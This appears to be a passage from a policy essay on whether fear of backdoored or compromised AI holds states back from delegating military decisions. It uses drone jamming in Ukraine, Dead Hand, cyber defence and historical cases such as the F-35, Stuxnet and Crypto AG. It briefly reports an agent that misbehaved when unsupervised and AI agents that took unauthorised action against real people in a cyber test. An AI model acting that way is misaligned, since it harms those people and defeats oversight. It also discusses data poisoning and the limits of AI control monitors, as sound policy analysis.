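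A state that builds its own model no longer has to worry about a foreign supplier compromising it, but an insider still could. Building at home also creates a conflict of interest, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes for the United States. All the institutions that can now evaluate the most advanced models belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a foreign state or to its developer, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the executive. A president might therefore see little danger in a model that the rest of the country had good reason to fear, and only the president's view of the danger would affect the decision to delegate.

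The easiest remedy is to leave a person nominally in charge. If that person approves whatever appears on the screen, the state has delegated the decision while appearing not to, and *p* and *L* are unchanged. This can happen without anyone choosing it. An article in Small Wars Journal warns that military decision-support tools gain authority through repeated use rather than formal delegation. Leaders would then never have to weigh *B* against *pL*.

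### What better checks would do

If fear of compromise does hold states back, better checks will lead them to delegate more. The largest loss a state should be willing to risk is *B* divided by *p*, which is about 118 when *B* is 1 and *p* is 0.85%. If better checks reduced *p* to 0.1%, that limit would rise to 1,000, and the state could delegate decisions that had been too dangerous before.

Suppose a military is considering 30 uses of AI, each with a gain of 1. A compromise would cause a loss of 100 in each of 10 uses and 900 in each of the other 20.

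| Situation | Uses delegated | Total gain | Expected loss from compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt is 0.85% | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Better checks reduce doubt to 0.1% | 30 | 30 | 19 |
| The military believes 0.1%, but the true figure is still 0.85% | 30 | 30 | 161.5 |

In the second row, every system is safer and the military is better off overall, but its expected harm from compromise more than doubles because it has delegated more dangerous decisions. In the third row, the checks have made the military more confident without making its systems safer. Its expected loss is more than five times its expected gain, and it would have done much better to keep its old doubts. New methods for finding backdoors could plausibly have this effect if they work less well against a determined enemy than in trials.

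Supporters of faster adoption already present security as a way to achieve it, as in the title of the America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation similarly expects people to hand more over to a military system with each gain in its speed and reliability, even while policy requires a person in the loop.

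Heavier use may make the systems a more attractive target. According to Banerjee and Aarne, more than 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily, and adversaries have a growing incentive to compromise government systems as agencies rely on them for intelligence and military work. A military that delegates because *p* is low today may therefore face a higher *p* by the time it depends on the system.

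People who want to keep machines out of decisions about killing would do better to support audits and rest their case on objections that would apply even to a perfectly secure machine. A case that relies on the fear of compromise will weaken as auditing improves, and if they oppose better auditing to preserve that fear, states that were going to delegate anyway will do so with less secure weapons. Klincewicz raises an objection that doesn't depend on security when he asks who would be responsible if a weapon killed innocent people although everyone involved had acted in good faith and within the laws of war.

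## When does insecurity push states toward more automation?

Fear of compromise can also make states automate faster. A commander who expects the enemy to jam a drone's radio link has a reason to let the drone guide itself, and a leader who might die in the first minutes of a war has a reason to arrange the response beforehand. Under the earlier decision rule, such weaknesses favour delegation because they make the human-run alternative worse. The argument for restraint applies only when the doubt is about the AI model itself.

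### The link: jammed drones in Ukraine

Many of Ukraine's strike drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video. A jammer fills the drone's radio frequencies with noise, which cuts off both the video and the pilot's commands. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones disrupt much wider areas. Frontline operators told CSIS of success rates of only 10% to 15% for most missions with small, cheap drones. Jamming also affects weapons that rely on satellite navigation. It cut the accuracy of Excalibur guided artillery shells from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues,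 2026).

Onboard guidance takes over at the end of a drone's flight. With the VGI-9, a widely used module, the pilot first flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming interferes, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is clear of the jamming. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on, and the module steers the drone the rest of the way. If the pilot locks on before the drone enters a jammer's range, the drone can reach the target without its link to the pilot. CSIS estimates that this kind of guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine.

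Those figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and the manufacturers had products to sell. Guidance also helps when hills block radio signals, when the video arrives two or three seconds late, and when tired pilots lack the skill to hit a moving vehicle, so jamming explains only part of the improvement. Still, even a much smaller gain than the one CSIS reports would make an army want the technology.

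Both Ukraine and Russia have adopted AI guidance for drones. In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The military newsletter Trench Art has since described AI guidance as widespread among Ukrainian drone units. The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites a Ukrainian specialist who says new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones also recognise targets and steer themselves onto them.

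So far, jamming has mostly led armies to delegate steering, not target selection. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Kostiuk and colleagues also report that people keep control of lethal decisions. As of June 2026, pilots still flew by hand to the target, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report on how jamming is driving the use of AI drones. Valle added that full autonomy was hardly desirable militarily.

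But jamming could also push armies to let drones find their own targets. The wider the jammed area, the earlier the pilot must hand over control. If jamming starts before the pilot can make out a target, the drone has to find one itself or turn back. The Ukrainian company ZIR System already makes a module that detects vehicles and soldiers and locks onto them from a kilometre away. The company is also working on drones that could search a zone and attack without a communications link.

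Armies can also respond by securing the link. A fibre-optic drone trails a cable, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports that these drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. A cable is much less practical over long distances. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes one-way attack drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres that use AI to home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones in this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Weak links seem to lead to autonomy mainly where armies have no practical way to secure them.

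### The commander: Perimeter and Dead Hand

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would cut off their command and destroy most of their missiles before anyone could order a launch. They also feared that the missile defences President Reagan had proposed would stop the missiles that survived. Their response is the best-known case of a state automating because it doubted that its commanders would survive. Popular accounts have exaggerated how much it automated.

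*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) separates two systems that many writers treat as one. Perimeter was a set of signal rockets that would broadcast launch orders by radio if an attack had knocked out other communications. The United States had similar rockets. Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union brought into service in 1985, was a wider system that could have used the Perimeter rockets. The rockets are better documented than Dead Hand. Accounts of how Dead Hand worked differ, even between chapters of the same book, and according to some, Russia still operates it.

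According to one detailed account, Soviet leaders would first send a preliminary command that prepared the nuclear forces to accept a launch order. Dead Hand would then check seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, it would check whether its links to the leadership still worked. If they did not, it would transfer launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, bypassing many layers of command. Those officers could then fire rockets that would transmit the launch order to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

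The popular picture of a machine that would launch a nuclear war by itself leaves out those officers. It is unclear how much difference they would have made. They had trained repeatedly to follow a checklist, and if the leadership had given permission and every condition was met, they might have launched as a matter of routine. The decision would then have been automated in practice, even though a person would have pressed the button.

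Soviet leaders apparently believed that Dead Hand made war less likely. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might launch on an uncertain warning, but could switch on Dead Hand and wait instead. If they were right, more automation reduced the danger of war in this case. Dead Hand also gave them less reason to worry about hidden compromise than a modern AI model would, because it followed fixed if–then rules that engineers could read and test, and it had no training data for an enemy to poison. Someone could still have tampered with its sensors or communications.

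The United States faced a similar threat but never built an equivalent, because it feared an accident could lead to nuclear catastrophe. It also had better warning satellites than the Soviets, so it may have had less need for such a system. In this case, distrust of a machine did prevent delegation, though the concern was accidents rather than sabotage.

A modern version might use AI to retaliate through computer networks. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, call this a "cyber dead hand". It would attack an enemy's infrastructure without human input if its own state had lost its leaders or its internet connection. They think it would appeal especially to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons, and that states would feel pressure to field such agents before testing them fully. No public evidence shows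 that any state has deployed one. A state would have to trust the model far more than it would have to trust Dead Hand's rules, because the model would plan the attack itself, possibly with nobody left to supervise it. The agent in the AdaptiveBackdoor demonstration misbehaved when it was unsupervised.

### The defenders: attacks at machine speed

Armed forces have long automated some defences because people react too slowly. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* reported in 2015 that at least 30 countries had systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically while a person supervises. AI-run hacking now creates similar pressure to automate cyber defence.

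The strongest recent evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and did not plant any way in. Specialists reviewed its security before OpenAI's models tried to break in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

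| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the AI Security Institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Progress has been quick. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

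The test favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results also don't show that people are too slow to respond. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, which could be long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and cut off its access. The low cost may be a bigger problem for defenders. An attacker could make 1,000 attempts at $168 each for $168,000, and a human team would struggle to investigate them all.

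Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning an automated response called Cyber Shield. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* quotes the agency's warning that attackers could "move at machine speed", cutting the time needed to find a target's weaknesses from weeks to minutes. Some of the system's AI agents would look for vulnerabilities while others defended networks in real time, and the system would repair flawed software on its own (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*).

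*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the same agency, the NCSC, thinks agentic defence is not ready to rely on. He argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails. A defending agent often gets no clear signal of whether its action worked, and a bad software patch can shut down the network it was meant to protect. He concludes that a person must weigh each action and answer for it. These concerns about error and accountability apply even if nobody has tampered with the agent.

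Defenders can also reduce the pressure to automate in a simpler way, by fixing well-known weaknesses in advance, which leaves fewer attacks to stop at machine speed. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of them exploited a new kind of weakness.

Doubt about the model could still become a serious obstacle. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A defensive agent needs permission to change live systems, and an intruder would want the same access. AI hacking also increases the risk of hidden compromise elsewhere, because an agent that can break into a well-defended company network might reach the servers where a military supplier keeps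 its training data. So the attacks that make fast automated defence attractive also make AI models harder to trust.

### Which part the state doubts

In each of these cases, a machine replaces the part that the state trusts least. In Ukraine that part is the communications link, and in the Soviet case it was the commander. Cyber defence is closer to the Soviet case because the doubt is about people, who may be alive and in contact but unable to act in time.

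| Part in doubt | Reason to automate | Remedy that keeps people in control | Danger if the machine is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | The drone can finish its attack without the pilot | Fibre-optic cable | The pilot may be unable to call it off |
| Commander's survival | The state can retaliate without its leaders | Advance authority for other officers | No senior leader remains to question a false alarm |
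| Speed of human defenders | Software can respond at once | Fixing known weaknesses in advance | The agent already has an intruder's access |
| AI model | None | Leaving the decision to people | People can reject its advice, if they notice the problem |

A state's general anxiety about hacking is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will delegate to AI. Two armies could spend the same amount on security in response to the same enemy, yet one could let its drones make more decisions while the other took decisions away from its targeting model.

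### What autonomy does to a compromised model

Onboard autonomy removes a weakness in communications but does not remove any backdoor in the model. In the earlier tank example, the painted pattern reaches the model through its camera, so the backdoor works just as well without a radio link.

Autonomy can also make a compromise harder to stop. As Defense One points out, a software kill switch works only if the communication link works and the weapon still obeys commands. Inside a jammed area, the pilot may also lose the video and never see the drone turn away from its target, so the army would learn little from each failure. Autonomy could make hijacking easier too. An enemy has to reproduce the controls of a remotely piloted aircraft to take it over, but might only need to change an autonomous aircraft's general instructions.

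The added danger depends on what the drone decides. Kostiuk and colleagues say that for the final strike the VGI-9 relies mainly on computer vision with deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A model that recognises tanks for itself is much more exposed to poisoning than a program that only follows a spot the pilot has marked, which offers a poisoner little to exploit. ZIR trained its recognition software on open-source data, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers increasingly reuse existing vision models to save time and money. An enemy could plant doctored pictures in the open-source data or in the data used to train those models. Ukrainian developers favour small models, which should be easier to check because TrojAI's detectors worked better on them than on large ones. But the developers also encrypt the software so that Russia can't copy it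 from a captured drone, and an army would need the supplier's cooperation to search the encrypted model for backdoors.

### When a state trusts none of them

In a major war, an army might distrust its radio links, its headquarters and its AI models all at once, and would then have to compare how much damage a compromise of each could do. Suppose that 15% of hand-flown drones and 75% of self-guided drones hit their targets, roughly in line with CSIS's figures. If a compromised model would make every self-guided drone miss, self-guided drones would still hit more targets on average unless the chance of compromise was above 80%.

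The limit is much lower if a compromised model would turn the drones on friendly vehicles. If it did so with the same hit rate, and the army counted each friendly loss as ten times as bad as an enemy loss was good, self-guidance would be worth using only if the chance of compromise were below about 7%. That is still well above the 0.85% chance that remained after the audit in the earlier example, so doubt about the model would rarely justify holding back cheap drones in a jammed area.

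Armies may also give more weight to the weaknesses they can see than to hidden ones. A unit that loses drones to jamming every week has plenty of evidence that its communication links are vulnerable but no evidence of a dormant backdoor, so commanders could easily automate to solve the jamming problem and underestimate the risk of a backdoor.

A state that trusts nothing completely can still choose machines simple enough to inspect. Dead Hand's fixed rules and a program that follows a marked spot both let a weapon system work without constant human contact, and neither needs a large model. Cyber defence has fewer such options, because fixed rules can block known attacks but are less useful against an attacker that tests ideas and builds its own tools, as the Astra models did. States may therefore first accept a model they cannot fully check when defending their own networks. A compromised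 agent there could do great damage without firing a weapon.

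## Did known insecurity slow the adoption of earlier weapons and military systems?

Known insecurity mostly did not slow adoption. In most well-documented cases, governments that knew or suspected a system was insecure kept using it while they worked on repairs. A few gave up a particular product, usually because they could replace it. None of these systems was an AI model, but the officials in charge had options similar to those for AI: abandon the system, change supplier, add a safeguard or accept the risk.

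We compare the cases by what people feared, who knew, what they did, and whether adoption slowed. We also consider how strong the evidence of compromise was. Testers have found weaknesses that an enemy might use in nearly every weapon they examined. Far fewer owners had reason to suspect that somebody had already used one, and fewer still could prove it. The owner of an AI model will often have only a suspicion, since no audit can yet rule out a backdoor in a large model.

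### American weapons after the warnings of 2013 and 2018

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. It warned that in a full-scale war, American guns, missiles and bombs might fail to fire, or might hit American troops. The report followed an 18-month study by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

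Some of the evidence came from exercises in which small teams of Pentagon hackers used tools that anyone could download. They disrupted the forces they were testing so badly that organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. That let the rest of the training go ahead, but it also meant the troops didn't have to practise fighting with systems they couldn't trust.

The task force judged it neither feasible nor affordable to protect every system against the best attackers. Rather than giving up computers, it proposed isolating a small part of the force, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, so that it would still work after a catastrophic attack. The rest of the fleet would keep flying with weaker protection.

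Five years later, Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that the problem was still widespread. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) found that nearly all the major weapon programmes that were operationally tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could ruin a mission. One two-person team broke into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

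Operators often failed to notice the test attacks. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. Another team forced a system to reboot, but the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. On a third system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so people had learned to ignore it.

Many officials running these programmes did not believe the warnings. Some told GAO that their systems were secure although nobody had tested them. Others dismissed test results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The testers replied that they usually had a few days or weeks, whereas a real enemy could spend months or years on an attack. Even undisputed findings did not always lead to repairs. In one case, testers returned to a system with 20 known vulnerabilities and found that the programme had fixed only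 one.

GAO also found a reason why the warnings had so little effect on purchases. Before the Pentagon develops a weapon, it compares the options in a study called an analysis of alternatives, and officials said these studies had not historically considered cybersecurity. The Pentagon was therefore unlikely to reject a design for being too easy to hack. This makes its record before about 2014, when it started to take the problem more seriously, a poor test of whether leaders will knowingly accept an insecure weapon.

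The record since then is a better test, and it supports the same conclusion. From 2014 the Pentagon issued at least 15 new policies and guidance documents on cybersecurity, and in 2017 it made cybersecurity a requirement for every programme. Meanwhile, it continued with plans to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons. The tests took place during development, so some of the flaws may have been fixed before the weapons entered service. But short tests would also have missed some flaws, and GAO thought the known ones were probably a small fraction of the total.

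Weapons already in service had security problems too. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* describes a Pentagon briefing, declassified in 2021, that disclosed cybersecurity risks in a guided missile, a missile warning system, a tactical radio and the B-2 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons. The details are classified, and the Air Force may have fixed the B-2's problems before it sent the bomber against Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Olejnik also cites a Defense Science Board report that mentions possible failed attempts to attack critical weapons by inserting malicious parts or code. Such attempts would be closer to hidden compromise than ordinary software flaws are, but nobody has publicly confirmed them.

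### The F-35 and its logistics software

The F-35 fighter is the best-documented example, because Pentagon testers have reported on it year after year. Much of their concern was about the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), the software that crews use to plan missions, order parts and guide repairs. An intruder who corrupted it might be able to ground aircraft without physical access to them.

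In its report for 2019, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, wrote that the F-35 programme had still not fixed vulnerabilities found in earlier tests. By then customers around the world had received 430 of the aircraft. The testers were worried enough about ALIS to want proof that the F-35 could operate without it. Programme officials said it could fly for at least 30 days without connecting to ALIS, according to The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War*, but the testers asked for longer trials. Being able to fly without ALIS would limit the damage from a compromise even if ALIS never became secure.

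The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024. By the end of September 2025, the American services alone had received 812 aircraft. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, for the year to that September, reports that testers ran only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests. The test team had lost many staff, and the programme had given its money to other priorities. The programme had made progress in fixing old flaws, but testers found new ones in the three tests. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, the programme office responded that it had successfully tested the security of ALIS and its replacement, ODIN, and strengthened their hardware.

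The F-35 programme did hold aircraft back for reasons other than cybersecurity. Problems with a new set of onboard computers delayed deliveries and put finished jets into storage. The services later agreed to take aircraft with some combat functions switched off. So the Pentagon would delay jets when pilots could see that they did not work, but not to let testers finish looking for ways to hack them. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that the average delivery in 2024 was 238 days late, and that the Pentagon planned to increase production until 2032 although the contractors could not keep up with existing orders.

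Foreign buyers also feared the supplier, as the Pentagon later would in its dispute with Anthropic. The F-35's logistics system, ALIS, sent data to the United States and to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, which could have revealed when and where a country was flying its jets. At least two countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data, according to an internal Pentagon document cited in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* (Insinna, 2019). Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who headed the programme, said he knew of no such threats. In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin $26 million to develop a tool that lets each country control what it sends, and some partners were using it within a year. The contract cost less than half the price of one F-35, so it was a far cheaper remedy than leaving the programme.

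A more serious fear spread in March 2025, when relations between the United States and its allies were poor. Newspapers across Europe asked whether the F-35 had a "kill switch" that would let the United States disable another country's aircraft. TWZ reported that Belgium's defence chief said there was no indication that this was possible. The United States would not need a secret switch, since it could withhold spare parts and software updates. The Week's *F-35 fighter jets may or may not have a 'kill switch'* (2025) reported that Rasmus Jarlov, a Danish member of parliament who said he had helped choose the F-35, regretted the choice and called American weapons a security risk.

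Canada and Portugal reconsidered their plans to buy the F-35, while the Netherlands and Norway defended the aircraft, Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025. Denmark announced that October that it would buy 16 more. Spain ruled out the F-35 in favour of European jets, but Fortune (2025) noted that President Trump had recently criticised Spain for refusing to commit to NATO's new spending target, so its motives are hard to separate. Switzerland's smaller order could easily be misread. It now expects about 30 aircraft instead of 36 because the price rose above its budget, according to *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026). Keeping all 36 would have cost another 1.1 billion francs.

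### Predator video, Iranian centrifuges and Crypto AG

The F-35's critics worried mostly about what an enemy or supplier could do. In some other cases, the owner kept a system despite evidence that someone had already gained access to it.

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from American Predator drones with a program that cost $26. American troops had found recordings of the video on a captured militant's laptop the year before. The Pentagon had known since the Bosnian war in the 1990s that the video link was unencrypted, but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. The militants could watch the video but could not steer the drones, so the interception compromised the system's confidentiality but not its integrity.

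The Air Force added encryption slowly. In 2012, no more than about half of its Predator and Reaper drones had it on all their links. Drone operations expanded meanwhile, and American drone strikes in Pakistan more than doubled between 2009 and 2010. Taking the drones out of service to add encryption would have deprived troops of surveillance during two wars, while the unencrypted links gave the enemy only an occasional view of what the drones saw.

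Iran's experience was much closer to hidden compromise. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium, and replayed normal readings to the operators, so their screens did not show why centrifuges were breaking down. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges before security researchers discovered the worm in 2010.

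After Stuxnet, Iran cleaned its computers, replaced the broken centrifuges and kept building. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The sabotage probably delayed enrichment, though estimates vary. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's point that Stuxnet's physical effects did not last. There is also little sign that fear of another attack made Iran hold back. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges in 2015, but in return for relief from economic sanctions.

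Crypto AG is the best precedent for a disloyal supplier. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments for their diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company, and they rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. Most of the details became public only in 2020, when the Washington Post and two European broadcasters obtained internal histories of the operation.

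Customers had grown suspicious long before that. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina believed its Crypto machines had exposed its messages. A company representative flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin, which gave other customers reason to wonder how the Americans had read them. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the scheme. After Bühler went public with his suspicions, about half a dozen countries suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

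These governments had some reason to keep buying from a supplier they had accused of spying. Few of them could design good cipher machines themselves, and another Western company might have had a similar arrangement with an intelligence service. If every available supplier is about equally suspect, changing supplier costs money without reducing the doubt much. A government that can't build an advanced AI model, and doubts American and Chinese companies alike, would be in the same position today.

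### *WarGames* and the nuclear floppy disks

In June 1983, while the Soviet Union was working on Perimeter and Dead Hand, Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into an American military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether that could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

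Schneider writes that Reagan's concern led to the first study of cyber vulnerability within the Defense Department. A Pentagon task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware had already described the dangers of shared military computers in 1970. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive that put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of protecting sensitive government computers. Congress cut back that role three years later because it did not want a spy agency supervising civilian systems.

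The fear concerned nuclear war, the president shared it, and the military's own experts agreed that it was justified. Even so, the United States spent billions of dollars over the following decades on digital technology for its nuclear forces. The technology gave commanders more accurate weapons and faster warning. According to Schneider, the government has still not resolved the cyber threat to those forces.

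The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to the nuclear forces, looks like an exception. It ran on IBM computers from the 1970s with no connection to the internet, and the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in it until 2019. The officer in charge of it said that year that nobody could hack something without an internet address, which makes it sound as if the Air Force had kept the old system for security.

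The evidence for inertia is stronger. When auditors drew attention to the disks in 2016, a Pentagon spokeswoman said the system remained in use because it still worked. The Pentagon already planned to modernise it because replacement parts were hard to find. If the Air Force had kept the disks mainly to stop hackers, it would have had little reason to plan to replace them. It eventually swapped them for secure digital storage.

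Security still affected the design. The Air Force modernised the storage but kept the system off the internet, preserving the isolation that made the old version hard to attack. But an outsider who saw only the floppy disks in 2015 could easily have mistaken slow purchasing for caution. People who study AI in nuclear command could make the same mistake, because nuclear forces are slow to adopt most new technology.

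### DJI drones, Hezbollah's pagers and the Moscow embassy

In August 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop flying drones from the Chinese company DJI, delete the company's apps and remove the batteries and storage cards. The order cited cyber vulnerabilities, and the main concern was that the drones might send sensitive data to China. The Army used DJI drones more than any other commercial brand and had cleared the company's products for flight more than 300 times.

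Security fears delayed small drones for some Army units and changed who supplied them, but the Army did not give up the technology. The Pentagon suspended purchases of all commercial drones in 2018, and Congress banned most military purchases of Chinese drones at the end of 2019. In 2020 the Pentagon published a list of approved alternatives, which were usually more expensive.

Ukraine had similar doubts about DJI but used its drones anyway. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, a Ukrainian minister accused Russia of using DJI's detection equipment to find Ukrainian drone pilots, which could get them killed. Ukrainian units flew DJI drones in huge numbers, and technicians altered the software to hide the pilots' positions. Giving up the drones was a nuisance for the US Army in 2017, but for a Ukrainian unit in 2022 it could mean not seeing the next attack, and no other supplier could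 provide as many drones at that price.

Switching to another product can go wrong, as it did for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Hezbollah believed Israel was tracking its members through their mobile phones, and in February 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told fighters and their families to get rid of their phones. The group relied more on pagers, which receive messages without revealing their location. Israeli intelligence had arranged the sale of thousands of these pagers and hidden explosives in their batteries.

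Reuters later reported that Hezbollah had checked the pagers by putting them through airport-style scanners, and that they set off no alarm. On 17 September 2024 the pagers exploded across Lebanon, and the group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israel had started selling the pagers before Nasrallah's speech, so the speech did not create the opportunity for the attack, but fear of one compromised device made Hezbollah more dependent on another.

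The same could happen with AI. If a military drops a supplier it distrusts and has only two or three approved alternatives, an enemy can work out in advance which models to attack. Switching in a hurry could even make compromise more likely if the new supplier has had less scrutiny.

According to the Defense Science Board, the Soviet Union bugged 16 IBM typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. A device inside each typewriter sent almost every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans found out only because an allied intelligence service told them about the bugging. Even then, about 25 NSA engineers had to work six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the device, and at first they argued over whether it might be a memory circuit that IBM had added.

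American inspectors also found listening devices throughout the new embassy being built in Moscow. The United States stopped work on it in 1985, later had American workers rebuild the top floors, and did not move in until 2000. The evidence was overwhelming, and diplomats could stay in their old building in the meantime. However, the embassy staff kept using typewriters after the NSA replaced their equipment.

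### Locks on nuclear weapons

Fear can also lead to a safeguard that allows a weapon to stay in service. By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe. Members of a congressional committee who toured the bases that year found NATO allies' jets ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs on board, in some places with a single American sentry with a rifle as the main safeguard. They worried that an allied government, a rogue officer or a thief could use one of the bombs without the president's permission.

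In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They addressed the fear that someone other than its owner would control a weapon. This differs from the usual fear of hidden compromise, because nobody suspected that the bombs had been altered.

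The locks did not reduce the number of weapons. The American stockpile in Europe kept growing until 1971, when it reached about 7,300. The locks may even have made this easier, because they addressed the committee's main objection to leaving bombs on allied aircraft.

Not everyone accepted the locks. Many officers worried that a lock could stop a legitimate launch, which is the "always" half of the always/never problem. For decades the Navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles and relied on procedures that required several people to act together. Britain's WE.177 bombs used a simple key, like one for a bicycle lock, until they left service in 1998. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had kept a similar code on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

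A coded lock is much easier to test than the safeguards available for AI, because it does one simple thing and engineers can check whether a weapon will arm without the code. The nearest equivalent for a targeting model would be AI control, but a monitor has to recognise harmful advice in order to block it, and it will sometimes make mistakes. An army could also defeat such a safeguard, for instance by telling officers to approve everything, as easily as the Air Force would have defeated its own lock by setting the code to eight zeros.

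### Why some owners stopped and others went on

| Case | What people feared | Who knew | What they did | Did adoption slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons after 2013 and 2018 | Enemies could disable or take over weapons | Testers and auditors, though many programme officials disagreed | Wrote new rules and tested more | No |
| F-35 | Intruders in ALIS, and American access to allies' data | Testers and partner governments | Repaired flaws and gave partners control over their data | Hardly, though other faults caused delays |
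| Predator video | Enemies could watch it | The Pentagon, since the 1990s | Added encryption over several years | No |
| Natanz | Another act of sabotage | Iran, after the damage | Cleaned computers and replaced centrifuges | Only while Iran repaired the damage |
| Crypto AG | The supplier was helping spies | Some customers suspected it | Most kept buying and a few left | A little |
| US nuclear computers after *WarGames* | Hackers could break in | The president and his generals | Ordered new protections | No |
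| Nuclear floppy disks | Hackers could reach a modern system | The Air Force | Kept the system offline | Yes, but mainly through inertia |
| DJI drones, US Army | Data could reach China | Army leaders | Banned them and approved other suppliers | Briefly, then the Army changed supplier |
| DJI drones, Ukraine | Russia could find the pilots | The government and its troops | Altered the software | No |
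| Hezbollah's phones | Israel could track them | Hezbollah's leaders | Relied more on pagers | The group changed to sabotaged devices |
| Moscow embassy | Listening devices | American inspectors | Stopped work and rebuilt the top floors | Yes, by about 15 years |
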